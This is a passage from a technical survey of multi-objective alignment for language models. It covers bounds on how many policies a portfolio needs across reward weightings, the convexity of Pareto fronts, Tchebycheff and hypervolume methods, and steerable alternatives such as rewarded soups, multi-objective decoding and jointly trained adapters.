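The loss is again a product of two small differences, one in direction and one in rewards. But the argument only shows that a small portfolio exists. The points on the sphere are targets in reward space, and a developer who trains for weight vectors fixed in advance can't aim for them. Choosing the best weights one at a time is also hard. According to *An Algorithm for Approximating Convex Pareto Surfaces Based on Dual Techniques*, using enumeration to find the weights that best limit the error takes exponentially more computation as objectives are added. The method it presents, with radiation therapy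 in mind, is practical for up to ten objectives.

No general construction can improve on the exponent (d − 1)/2. Suppose the achievable set is the part of the unit ball where no coordinate is negative. The best policy for w then lies on the surface, in the direction of w. A policy at an angle θ to that direction loses at least ‖w‖(1 − cos θ), which is close to ‖w‖θ²/2 for small angles, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. So each policy serves only the weightings within an angle on the order of √δ. Comparing the area one policy can serve with the whole area shows that δ = 0.01 requires at least 5 policies for two rewards, 15 for three and 37 for four.

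### A case that needs exponentially many policies

Those rates apply to a fixed number of rewards as the tolerance shrinks. A construction in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) shows that a large number of rewards can force a large portfolio even when the tolerance is loose. Wang built the construction to prove a result about data, but the consequence for portfolios follows in a few lines.

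Suppose responses to one prompt are judged on 128 criteria, with a reward of 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each failed. Wang proves that there can be at least e⁸, or about 2,981, responses that each meet exactly 64 criteria, with any two differing on at least 32. Any two of these responses therefore both meet at most 48 of the same criteria. If the weight is divided equally among the 64 criteria that one response meets, that response scores 1 and each of the others scores at most 48/64, or 0.75.

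A policy that gives the chosen response with probability p scores at most 0.75 + 0.25p at this weighting. It loses less than 1/8 only if p is above one half, and no policy can give two different responses with probability above one half each. The portfolio therefore needs a separate policy for each of the 2,981 responses. By the same argument, a portfolio needs at least e^(d/16) policies for any even d of at least 128.

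A weak KL penalty doesn't reduce the number of policies needed by much. If the reference model assigns equal probability to each of the 2,981 responses and β = 0.01, always giving the same response incurs a penalty of only 0.08. A tolerance of 0.04 still requires all 2,981 policies.

So no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of policies in the worst case. But the example requires 128 criteria that the available responses can satisfy in thousands of very different combinations. Real rewards may conflict far less. In the HelpSteer experiment, a grid of 14,911 points led to a portfolio of five policies.

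### When only a few rewards matter

Kim and colleagues describe two situations in which a developer can avoid most of this growth. In the first, each user cares about only a few rewards. Suppose there are 19 rewards and every user puts all the weight on at most four of them. Each set of four rewards corresponds to one face of the simplex, so every user's weighting lies on at least one of 3,876 faces. PALM can build a grid on each face, then search and prune the combined grid.

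With 16 values per coordinate, as in the largest HelpSteer grid, a grid over all 19 rewards would have about 5 × 10²² points, while the faces together have about 48 million. That number is still large, but it grows only polynomially with the number of available rewards. Going from 19 rewards to 38 would multiply the number of faces by 19.

For weightings with at most S nonzero entries, the corollary bounds the portfolio by

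S(ed/S)^S · (2 + (6/μ)·log(3/α))^(S−1),

with a relative error of up to 12μ and an absolute error of up to 6(SαR_max + μf_max). The factor (ed/S)^S is a simple upper bound on the number of faces, and for d = 19 and S = 4 it is about 27,800, seven times the true number. The constants are loose too. At μ = 0.1 the relative error could exceed 100%, so that part of the guarantee is empty. Applying the main theorem to each face separately gives the sharper 2μ.

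Few people's preferences are exactly sparse. Kim and colleagues also consider users who put a small share m of their weight outside the chosen S rewards, and say that the guarantee weakens accordingly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dropping that share and rescaling the rest changes any policy's value by at most m. The loss therefore grows by at most 2m, or 0.1 for a user with 5% of their weight outside the S rewards.

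In the second situation, the rewards overlap. If a fifth reward is always the average of the first two, a user who gives it a weight of 0.2 has the same preferences as one who instead adds 0.1 to the weight of each of those two, so the fifth reward requires no new policies. If the fifth reward is only within η of that average, this substitution adds at most 2η to the loss.

This works only if the combination has non-negative weights. For example, a reward for detail may be almost perfectly negatively correlated with a reward for brevity, but no positive weight on brevity can represent a preference for detail. A portfolio built only for brevity and helpfulness might therefore contain no suitable policy for a user who wants long answers.

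To choose four of the 19 HelpSteer rewards, Kim and colleagues scored 2,000 responses from the base model and measured the rank correlations between rewards. They left out verbosity and complexity, compared all 2,380 sets of four from the remaining 17, and took the set whose correlation matrix had the largest determinant, which favours rewards that overlap little. This ensures that the four are not redundant, but not that the other 15 are close to combinations of them. The correlations between rewards may also weaken once training pushes a policy towards one reward, since they were measured on the base model's responses.

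### Many policies don't require much more data

The number of policies and the amount of data grow at very different rates. Wang's main result concerns a learner in a finite decision problem who knows the rewards but not how actions change the situation. The learner can query a simulator, which takes a situation and an action and returns a possible next situation. From a single dataset, the learner must be able to produce a policy within ε of the best for any weighting that someone names later. Up to other logarithmic factors, the number of queries this takes in the worst case is

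(situations × actions × H³/ε²) · min{situations, log(e·d)},

where H measures how many steps ahead rewards still count. Going from four rewards to 19 raises log(e·d) from 2.4 to 3.9. The grid with 16 values per coordinate grows over the same range from 14,911 points to 5 × 10²².

The logarithm comes from a sampling argument. For any weighting, we can draw k of the d rewards at random in proportion to their weights and average them. If k is at least log(4 × situations × actions)/(2η²), at least one such average is within η of the weighted reward for every situation and action. There are at most d^k of these averages, and they can replace the infinitely many weightings. The data needed to be accurate for every reward in a list at once grows with the logarithm of the list's length, here k·log d. Wang then uses a series of increasingly fine approximations, because using only the finest would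 add a factor of about H²/ε².

The same argument limits the number of policies to d^k, which is polynomial in d for a fixed problem and tolerance. This limit is of little practical use because k can be large. With 1,000 situation-action pairs and η = 0.1, k is 415. The limit is consistent with the example with 128 criteria, because the number of possible responses there grows exponentially with the number of rewards, and k grows with it.

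A language model that answers once has no changing situation to learn about, so Wang's result doesn't apply directly, but measuring a policy follows a similar rule. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and each prompt gets one response, then by a standard bound about 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate four average rewards to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 1,300 are enough for 19 rewards. Every weighted sum of the estimates is then also accurate to within 0.05, so the same responses work for every weighting. Training runs can't be reused this way when each oracle call is a fine-tuning run, because each run yields a policy for only one weighting.

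## Which trade-offs do weighted sums miss?

Suppose three policies have expected rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third beats each of the others on one reward, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the two rewards have weights t and 1 − t, the first two policies score t and 1 − t, so the better one scores at least 0.5. The third always scores 0.4, so no weighting selects it. A portfolio of the first two policies therefore contains an optimal policy for every weighting, even though it omits the only policy that balances the two rewards.

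How much this matters depends on whether the provider can combine policies. If a coin flip decides which of the first two policies answers each prompt, the average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both. In the earlier example, no weighting selected the policy with rewards (0.6, 0.75). Sending 60% of prompts to C and 40% to B earns (0.6, 0.78), which is equal on the first reward and better on the second.

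### What mixtures can reach

A mixture that uses policy π with probability p and policy π' otherwise has expected rewards p·R(π) + (1 − p)·R(π'). Every point on the line segment between two achievable reward vectors is therefore achievable, so the achievable set is convex. Because a language model samples its responses at random, a single model can in principle implement the mixture by giving each response the probability p·π(y|x) + (1 − p)·π'(y|x). The mixture's KL penalty is at most the same weighted average of the two policies' penalties.

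A convex set has no dents, so we can draw a line (or a plane, for three rewards) through any point on its Pareto front with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives a weight vector for which the point is optimal. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for language models, showing that training on weighted sums can recover the entire Pareto front if the model can reach the highest weighted sum for every weighting and can represent every probability distribution over responses.

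A similar result holds for approximate portfolios. Suppose there is no penalty and a portfolio loses at most δ at every weighting. Then for any achievable reward vector r, some mixture of portfolio members falls short of r by at most δ on every reward at once. To prove this, consider a game in which one player picks a mixture with rewards y, the other picks a weight vector w, and the first player receives w·(y − r). For any w, some portfolio member gives the first player at least −δ. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture then guarantees at least −δ against every w, including those that put all the weight on one reward. So if a provider is willing to mix policies, a portfolio that covers every weighting to within δ also covers the whole Pareto front to within δ.

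### When a coin flip is no substitute

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help lowering their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a country with lower taxes is harmless but useless to most people. A policy that picks one of these at random may have a reasonable average score on each reward, but no user gets a good answer. A short list of legal deductions would serve the user better, even if it scored only 0.4 on each reward.

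Suppose a user judges each response by the lower of its two rewards. Every response from the coin flip scores 0, while the balanced response scores 0.4. If the user took the lower of the two long-run averages instead, the coin flip would score 0.5 and the balanced response 0.4. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the first criterion is called expected scalarised returns and the second is called scalarised expected returns.

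A preference about single responses can still fit a weighted sum if the developer adds the lower of the two rewards as a third reward function. The three vectors become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With equal weights on the first two rewards, the balanced policy is best once the new reward's weight exceeds 0.2. The new reward also gives the portfolio another dimension to cover. Adding a reward this way doesn't work for a non-linear preference over long-run averages. For those preferences, other researchers have built portfolios based on p-means, a family that includes the ordinary average and the minimum.

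### Flat stretches of the front

With mixtures allowed, the front in the example is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every point on it scores 0.5 at equal weights, and one of the ends scores highest at any other weighting. A developer who wants rewards of exactly (0.7, 0.3) therefore can't get them by choosing weights, and two training runs at equal weights could end at very different points on the segment. The portfolio guarantee still holds because all these points have the same weighted value at equal weights, and the guarantee doesn't constrain the balance between the rewards.

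A KL penalty removes the ties if training finds the exact optimum. Suppose again that the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. With β = 0.1, weights of about (0.542, 0.458) produce the 70:30 split. But the split is sensitive to the weights, especially when β is small. With β = 0.1, raising the first weight from 0.35 to 0.65 raises the first response's probability from about 5% to 95%. With β = 0.01, raising the weight from 0.485 to 0.515 has the same effect.

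### Do trained language models have dented fronts?

Several recent papers argue that weighted sums are inadequate for language models because the fronts are non-convex. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the non-convexity to training, in which random responses from a parameterised model create "highly non-linear and non-convex mappings from parameters to objectives".

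The front can be convex even when the mapping from parameters to rewards is not. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives the first of two responses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), earning rewards (p, 1 − p). Both rewards are S-shaped functions of θ, neither convex nor concave, but the reward vectors still form a straight line. Non-convexity in the parameters can make the best policy hard to find even when the front is convex.

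### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first keeps the user's weights and multiplies every weighted reward in a training step by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV).

Hypervolume (HV) is the area, or the volume with more than two rewards, of the region that a set of policies dominates above a fixed reference point. ΔHV is the amount that the latest checkpoint added to it. The same factor multiplies the rewards of every response in a step, so it doesn't change the balance between the rewards or which policy has the highest weighted reward. The method may speed up training, but it cannot direct training toward a dent. In standard GRPO, one of the training algorithms in the experiment, the factor cancels out because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of responses.

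The second method changes the weights themselves. Write ∇J_i for the gradient of objective i, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. After each step, the new weights are proportional to

w_i · exp(η·I_i/μ), where I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_d).

Here η is the learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight when its gradient is large and improving it also helps the others. The method takes no preferences from the user. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by choosing the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives after the next step, so the method ultimately optimizes a weighted sum with equal weights.

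They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table compares the gradient-based method with fixed weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Each cell gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the undominated checkpoints from training. The last column gives results for the same fixed weights in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one.

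| Training algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.764 / 1375 / 0.830 | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.815 / 1100 / 0.905 | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 |

The gradient-based method matches or beats the fixed weights from its own experiment on every measure. A policy that is at least as good on every reward also has at least as high a weighted sum, whatever the weights. So the fixed-weight runs apparently missed the optimum of their own objective, which a dent can't explain. The last column supports this reading, because with different training settings the same fixed weights gave shorter responses than the gradient-based method under REINFORCE and RLOO. The REINFORCE figure is a best case, since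 Lu and colleagues repeated those runs three times and reported the one that converged fastest.

The hypervolume method beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. Lu and colleagues report that their methods helped little with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening responses consistently lowered accuracy. If dents in the Pareto front were the main problem, the methods should have helped most in such cases, where the rewards conflict.

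### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z, whose entries are at least as high as any achievable reward. Training minimises

max_i w_i(z_i − R_i(π)).

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5. The policy at (0.4, 0.4) has 0.3, so the method selects it over them. If mixtures are available, a coin flip between the first two policies does better still, with 0.25. The method can also select individual points on a flat stretch. For example, on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), weights of (0.7, 0.3) select the point (0.7, 0.3).

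The maximum is awkward to optimise because only the worst objective drives each update. According to *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, training on it directly often leads to oscillation and stagnation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, proposed a smooth version, which *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes as a quantity to maximise:

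−μ·log Σ exp(w_i(z_i − R_i(π))/μ).

The smooth version approaches the hard maximum as its smoothing parameter μ shrinks, and it ranks policies almost as a weighted sum would when μ is large. In the example with equal weights and no mixtures, the balanced policy ranks first when μ is below about 0.6, and the extremes rank first above that. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that under certain conditions the smooth version can find every Pareto-optimal policy. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that the smooth version was more stable and performed better than the classical version for language models.

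At each step, the smooth version acts like a weighted sum whose weights shift towards the objectives that lag behind. Objective i's effective weight is proportional to w_i·exp(w_i(z_i − R_i(π))/μ). If the achievable set is convex, the policy it finds is also optimal for a weighted sum with the final effective weights, so the method finds no trade-offs that weighted sums miss, though it may offer better control over which trade-off it finds.

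*Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) builds an algorithm called STOMP on this idea. STOMP extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and uses the rewards' observed distributions to put them on a common scale. In tests on three protein language models and three laboratory datasets of protein fitness, STOMP had the highest hypervolume in eight of the nine settings. This is good evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether STOMP filled a dent in the front or pushed the whole front outwards, since either can raise the hypervolume.

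### Training several policies together

Mukherjee and colleagues had already used hypervolume as the training objective in 2024. Their method, HaM, trains K policies jointly to maximise

Σ_S (−1)^(|S|−1) · Π_j min_{k in S} L_j(θ_k),

where S runs over all non-empty groups of policies. L_j(θ_k) measures how much probability policy k gives to the responses in a dataset that score well on objective j, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two policies and two objectives, this is the area of two rectangles minus their overlap, so it rewards policies that are both good and different from each other.

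The HaM experiments used five policies that shared most of one network, built on OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The baselines were models trained separately on weighted sums (five for each pair of objectives, ten for the one combination of three) and a model that takes the desired rewards in its prompt. Across four combinations of objectives, each with three training set-ups, HaM's front dominated both baselines in six of twelve cases. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it did so in one of three. Each point on these fronts came from one policy's answers to one cluster of similar prompts. Their shape therefore partly reflects differences between prompts, and can't show whether the front of achievable average rewards curves inward.

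Hypervolume is also a poor guide to a portfolio's worst-case gap. The pair of policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a hypervolume of zero measured from the origin, although it loses nothing at any weighting. The single policy at (0.4, 0.4) has a hypervolume of 0.16 but loses 0.6 at either extreme weighting.

### Where a dent could come from

A dent may come from a restriction on the policies. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that deterministic policies are enough for a single reward but generally not for several. A language model becomes deterministic when the provider always takes its most probable next token. On a single prompt, this can leave the dent in the example. Over many prompts the dent mostly disappears, because a model can answer half of them with the first kind of response and the rest with the second.

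Limited capacity could also cause dents. A small network, or a small set of trainable weights added to a large one, might be able to represent each of two policies but not their mixture. A provider who has both policies can still produce the mixture by choosing between them at random. Zhong and colleagues report convex fronts in experiments with up to ten objectives, but the evidence from models trained on weighted sums is weak because that training misses any trade-offs that lie in a dent.

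Most conclusions about portfolios hold in both cases. A weighted sum has the same maximum over a dented set as over the set with its dents filled in, so opt(w) doesn't change. It remains convex whether or not the front is. Kim and colleagues prove their guarantee for any class of policies, and their bound on the portfolio's size still holds. The quadratic bound on losses under a KL penalty may fail, because it assumes that training can reach every distribution over responses. Without mixing, the portfolio can also leave out balanced policies that some users would prefer.

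An optimiser that stops short is a more serious problem, because the policy trained for a weighting may then be far from the best one for it. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Tchebycheff method for non-convex objectives, but guarantees only a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves every objective at once. A much better policy may still exist further away. The portfolio is then near-optimal only relative to what the training method can achieve.

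A developer can check for this by scoring every trained policy at every weighting used in training. If another policy scores higher than the one trained for a given weighting, that training run fell short of the optimum, whatever the shape of the front. The better policy can replace it in the portfolio, even if it came from dynamic weighting or a Tchebycheff objective, because the guarantee depends only on the value a policy reaches. If a mixture of two policies beats an undominated policy on every reward, this suggests that the front is non-convex there, and the developer has to ask whether users would accept the mixture.

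## Can a single model that accepts any weighting replace the portfolio?

If a steerable model performs well at every weighting, a provider has little reason to train several policies and match each user to one. The earliest steerable systems for language models combine models that were each trained on one reward. Most newer ones use a single model trained on many weightings.

### Averaging parameters

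Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, make one copy of a pre-trained model for each reward and fine-tune it on that reward alone. If θ_i stands for the parameters of copy i, the policy for coefficients λ has the parameters

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_dθ_d.

This takes d training runs in total. The averaged model is the same size as each specialist, so after averaging, generating text takes no more compute than with an ordinary model.

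A neural network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good models need not produce a good model. Rame and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity, which here means that, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the specialists' scores, taken with the same weights. They found that this held when all the specialists started from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

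Averages of two specialist models, which needed only two training runs, came close to matching a series of models trained separately for different weightings. The measure was the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For summaries of Reuters news, the averages scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.

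However, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* proves that, under a KL penalty, averaging the specialists' parameters may not produce the best policy for a weighting, whatever proportions are used. It also gives a simple example in which averaging fails. An attention layer depends on the product of two matrices, Q and K, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the reversed model with the original in equal parts cancels both matrices. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to produce an exact reversal, but the example shows that the result of averaging depends on how the parameters are arranged as well as on what the models do.

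Even when a suitable average exists, its coefficients may differ from the user's weights. Rame and colleagues therefore suggest sampling coefficient vectors, generating responses with each, and keeping the vector whose responses score best on the user's reward. A provider who does this is already choosing from a finite list.

### Multiplying predictions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method that Shi and colleagues propose, combines the specialists' output probabilities instead of their parameters. For whole responses, this is exact. Suppose each specialist is the true optimum for its reward under the same KL penalty, so that

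π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x, y)/β)/Z_i(x),

where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

Π π_i(y|x)^(w_i) = π_ref(y|x)^(w₁ + … + w_d) · exp[(w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_dr_d(x, y))/β] / Π Z_i(x)^(w_i).

The weights sum to 1, so the reference model's probability appears to the power of 1. The denominator is the same for every response, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the formula for π_w, the best policy for the weighting. So d specialists contain enough information to reconstruct the best policy for every weighting.

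The specialists must share a reference model and a penalty strength. If specialist i was trained with strength β_i, the exponent contains w_ir_i/β_i, so halving a specialist's penalty strength doubles its effective weight.

The specialists must also be close to optimal. Suppose each specialist's log-probability is within L of the correct value for every response. The combined log-probability is then within 2L of the correct value, because rescaling can add a second error of the same size. By the KL identity, the loss is therefore at most 2βL. Shi and colleagues prove another bound, 2e^C·L, where C limits how far the reference model is from each specialist. L can be large for long responses. An error of 0.01 per token over 256 tokens gives L = 2.56, so the first bound is about 0.05 for β = 0.01 and 0.51 for β = 0.1.

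### What the token-by-token rule leaves out

No computer can list every possible response to find the rescaling factor. MOD therefore applies the product rule to one token at a time. Given the text so far, it scores each possible next token s by

Π π_i(s | x, text so far)^(w_i)

and, in the main experiments, takes the token with the highest score. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the raw scores that the specialists assign to each token.

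The exact probability of the next token under π_w has an additional factor,

C(s) = Σ_z Π π_i(z | x, text so far, s)^(w_i),

where z runs over every way of finishing the response after s. If the specialists agree on how to continue, C(s) is 1. If they would continue in very different ways, it is close to 0. The token-by-token rule treats it as 1 for every token, and so overrates tokens after which the specialists disagree.

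A small example shows how much this can matter. A response starts with token A or token B. After A, it can end in two ways, with rewards (1, 0) or (0, 1). After B, it can end in only one way, with rewards (0.7, 0.7). The reference model chooses A and B equally often, and after A it chooses each ending equally often. The two rewards have equal weights, and β = 0.1.

| Policy | Starts with A | Starts with B | Value at (0.5, 0.5) |
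|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Specialist for either reward | 91% | 9% | 0.42 |
| Best policy for equal weights | 12% | 88% | 0.64 |
| Token-by-token rule | 91% | 9% | 0.48 |

Both specialists usually start with A, because each one's highest-scoring response on its own reward starts with A. They then give high probability to opposite endings, so C(A) is only about 0.013. The token-by-token rule omits this factor and starts with A, after which it can only choose between two lopsided responses. Its value is lower than the reference model's. If it always takes the most probable token, it never reaches the balanced response.

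The example is extreme, and MOD has done well in experiments. Shi and colleagues report that with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging did. MOD did less well than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

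MOD needs a prediction from every specialist for each token it generates, so the computation per query grows in proportion to the number of rewards. The provider must also keep all the specialists in memory. This takes much less memory if they share one base model and differ only in low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to a frozen network's layers.

### Guiding a frozen model

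A provider can also leave the main model untouched and train a second model to steer it. *GenARM* (2024) trains an autoregressive reward model for each quality. This is a language model whose log-probability for each token serves as that token's reward. It can be smaller than the model it steers. *PARM* (2025) builds on this approach with one reward model that takes the weight vector as an input. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single reward model and gives the rule for the next token as

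π_base(s | x, text so far) · π_θ(s | x, text so far, w)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

Here π_base is the frozen model and π_θ is the reward model. For each token, GenARM runs the frozen model once and each of the d reward models once, while PARM needs two passes regardless of the number of rewards. The rule again leaves out the sum over possible continuations, so it only approximates the policy that the same formula defines for whole responses.

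Adding objectives can reduce quality even when the added computation is small. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests RMOD, which chooses between candidate blocks of text and adjusts the weights to favour whichever objective is doing worst. Finding these weights added less than 4.5% to the time per token compared with other controlled-decoding methods. But the worst-case reward fell for both RMOD and an equal-weight baseline as the number of objectives rose to ten.

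### Training one model on many weightings

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLP, which repeatedly samples a weighting during training and updates the model for it. The model can receive the weighting through its prompt, its parameters, or both. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the parameter version feeds the weighting into the attention layers. On two summarisation datasets, CLP produced better fronts than earlier methods. CLP trains the model on intermediate weightings, whereas rewarded soups rely on averages of specialists to handle them.

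Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use only the prompt. Each training step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

- Draw a weight vector and write the weights in front of the prompt.
- Generate two responses and score both on every reward.
- Add up each response's scores with the chosen weights, and label the response with the higher total as the preferred one.
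- Update the model on this pair with direct preference optimisation.

Generating a response then takes one pass per token through one model. Using a single training run may not save much training, however. For two rewards, Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each specialist for one, so the total amount of training was about equal.

A language model judge compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those from each of several baselines, and MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher. On reward scores, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated every baseline except averages of specialists trained with online DPO. Each specialist scored highest on its own reward but poorly on the other, so their averages gave worse trade-offs between the two.

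A model that takes the weighting in its prompt can also fail without any obvious sign in the interface. Gupta and colleagues varied how often training used extreme or balanced weightings. With mostly extreme weightings, the model for helpfulness and harmlessness learned to be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In the summarisation task, training mostly on balanced weightings made the responses cluster around a single trade-off. A better distribution of weightings solved both problems, but the right distribution differed between the tasks.

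### A target that differs from the weighted sum

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in front of the prompt. Its method, MOC, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the average reward vector and the weight vector, to make the model's rewards follow the user's weights more closely. At each step, MOC automatically sets the balance between this penalty and the weighted rewards.

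A single model that accepts any weighting can conflict with the portfolio's definition of success. With equal weights, a policy with rewards (0.8, 0.7) has a weighted sum of 0.75, while one with rewards (0.5, 0.5) has a weighted sum of 0.5. The first is better on both rewards, but the second matches the weight vector exactly, so the penalty favours it if the allowed error is small. He et al. acknowledge that higher rewards are not always better for their purpose, but a user whose preferences follow the weighted sum would prefer the first policy.

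The MOC experiments used Llama models and 11 weightings. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single A6000 graphics card during training. For humour and helpfulness, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separately trained models and 6.1 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC had 10.2, the separate models 9.0 and rewarded soups 8.9. The separate models covered only five weightings, which put them at a disadvantage because adding points can raise hypervolume but never lower it. This alone is unlikely to explain the large gap for humour and helpfulness, so the separate training runs probably also fell short of their optima.

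### Mixing adapters

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes hierarchical experts (HoE), a method that falls between a portfolio and a steerable model. HoE compresses existing specialists into adapters and merges some of them into further adapters for intermediate weightings. Small routers, each trained for a particular weighting, set how much each adapter contributes at every layer. For a new weight vector, the system finds the nearest experts and blends them.

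Li and colleagues argue that one set of parameters can excel at only a limited range of weightings. For instance, a model trained uniformly on all weightings often does worse at equal weights than a model trained only for equal weights. HoE therefore keeps several experts, but its designers still have to decide which weightings should have one, a problem close to the one PALM solves.

The HoE paper tests its method on 14 objectives and 200 weightings, and reports that its Pareto fronts approach those of separately trained models. The paper also describes HoE as requiring no model training, but the routers need training, and so do the specialists unless they already exist.

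A simpler design does better in the newest comparison. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) presents LambdaMix, which has one adapter per reward and adds the adapters to the base model in proportion to the weights. The mixing rule is the same as in rewarded soups, but the adapters are trained together. In each training step, one weight vector sets both the mixture that generates the responses and the importance of each reward in the update.

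LambdaMix had to vary both the mixture and the importance of the rewards during training for the weights to have a large effect. On a helpfulness and harmlessness task with Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved its average helpfulness score over a range of 1.93. That range shrank to 0.12 when training varied only the mixture and to 0.14 when it varied only the importance of the rewards.

On the same task and model, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, while a prompt-conditioned version of CLP had 0.776. The prompt-conditioned model also responded much less to the weights, with a helpfulness range of 0.30. The researchers' own implementations of MOC and Panacea (Zhong and colleagues' method) responded even less. These implementations were adapted to a different training algorithm, so the original methods may perform better. On Olmo 3 7B, HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix both on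 this task and on mathematics problems with formatting instructions, where the hypervolumes were 0.558 and 0.529.

Karouzos and Aletras made the comparison that matters most for portfolios, between the steerable model LambdaMix and ten separately trained specialists. They trained the specialists with two algorithms, at five weightings each. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, beating all ten specialists on both scores. The better of the two specialists trained for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. Each specialist had the same training budget as the whole of LambdaMix. So at least in this experiment, LambdaMix gained flexibility without losing quality. The specialists' results also show how far a single fine-tuning run can fall short of the best policy for its own weighting.

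### Training, memory and computation

Karouzos and Aletras give the following costs for Qwen3.5-9B and two rewards. A completion is one response that the model generates during training.

| Method | Training runs | Completions | Stored adapter parameters | Weightings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
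| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

A portfolio of five policies takes as many training runs as the five specialists, or more if PALM trains policies that it later removes. A steerable model therefore saves the most in training.

Memory matters much less if the policies are adapters. One adapter of 6.6 million parameters is about 0.07% of the size of a 9-billion-parameter model and takes about 13 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. All five add less than 0.4% to the model, and a provider could store a hundred in less than a tenth of the memory that the base model needs. This weakens one argument for a small portfolio, that storing many fully fine-tuned models takes a lot of memory.

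The computation per query depends on how the method combines its parts. The next table lists this computation for d rewards and a portfolio of k policies.

| Method | Model passes per token | What a change of weights requires |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 1 | Switching to another policy |
| Rewarded soups | 1 | Averaging the parameters again |
| MOD | d | Nothing beyond new exponents |
| PARM | 2, one of them through the reward model | A new input to the reward model |
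| CLP with prompts, MO-ODPO, MOC | 1 | A new prompt prefix |
| HoE, LambdaMix | 1, plus the adapters | New proportions for the adapters |

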